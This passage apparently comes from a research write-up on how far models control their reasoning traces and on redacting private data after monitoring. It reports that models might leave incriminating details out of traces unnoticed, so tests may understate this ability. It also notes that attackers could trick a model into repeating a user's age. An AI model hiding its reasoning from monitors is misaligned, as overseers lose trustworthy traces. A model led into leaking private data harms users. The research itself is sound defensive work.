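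The study also makes the low compliance scores less reassuring. Two of the open-weight models began their traces with the word "Okay" more than 98% of the time, even when told to write in capitals or in Spanish. They broke the instruction with their first word, so the test couldn't show how much control they had over the rest of the trace. Van Deventer and colleagues point out that a model can leave out an incriminating detail halfway through without changing its usual opening, so the tests may understate how well models can do this.

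### Monitoring first and redacting afterwards

A company that runs its own model can avoid much of the conflict between monitoring and privacy by removing private data after the trace has been monitored. The model could write its full trace, including "The user's age is 34", and a monitor inside the company could check it for signs of an attack. A filter would then replace the private values before anyone displayed the trace, stored it in a log or forwarded it to another agent. Letting the monitor see the age would reveal nothing new to the company, which already has it from the user's profile.

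The software could also redact only these copies and let the model continue from the original trace. This should avoid the loss of utility that RANA caused, because the model would never read the placeholders. But the model would still have the full trace when it wrote its answer or its next tool call, so an attacker could trick it into repeating the user's age. RANA reduces that risk by removing the age from the trace before the model writes its answer, although the age remains in the profile.
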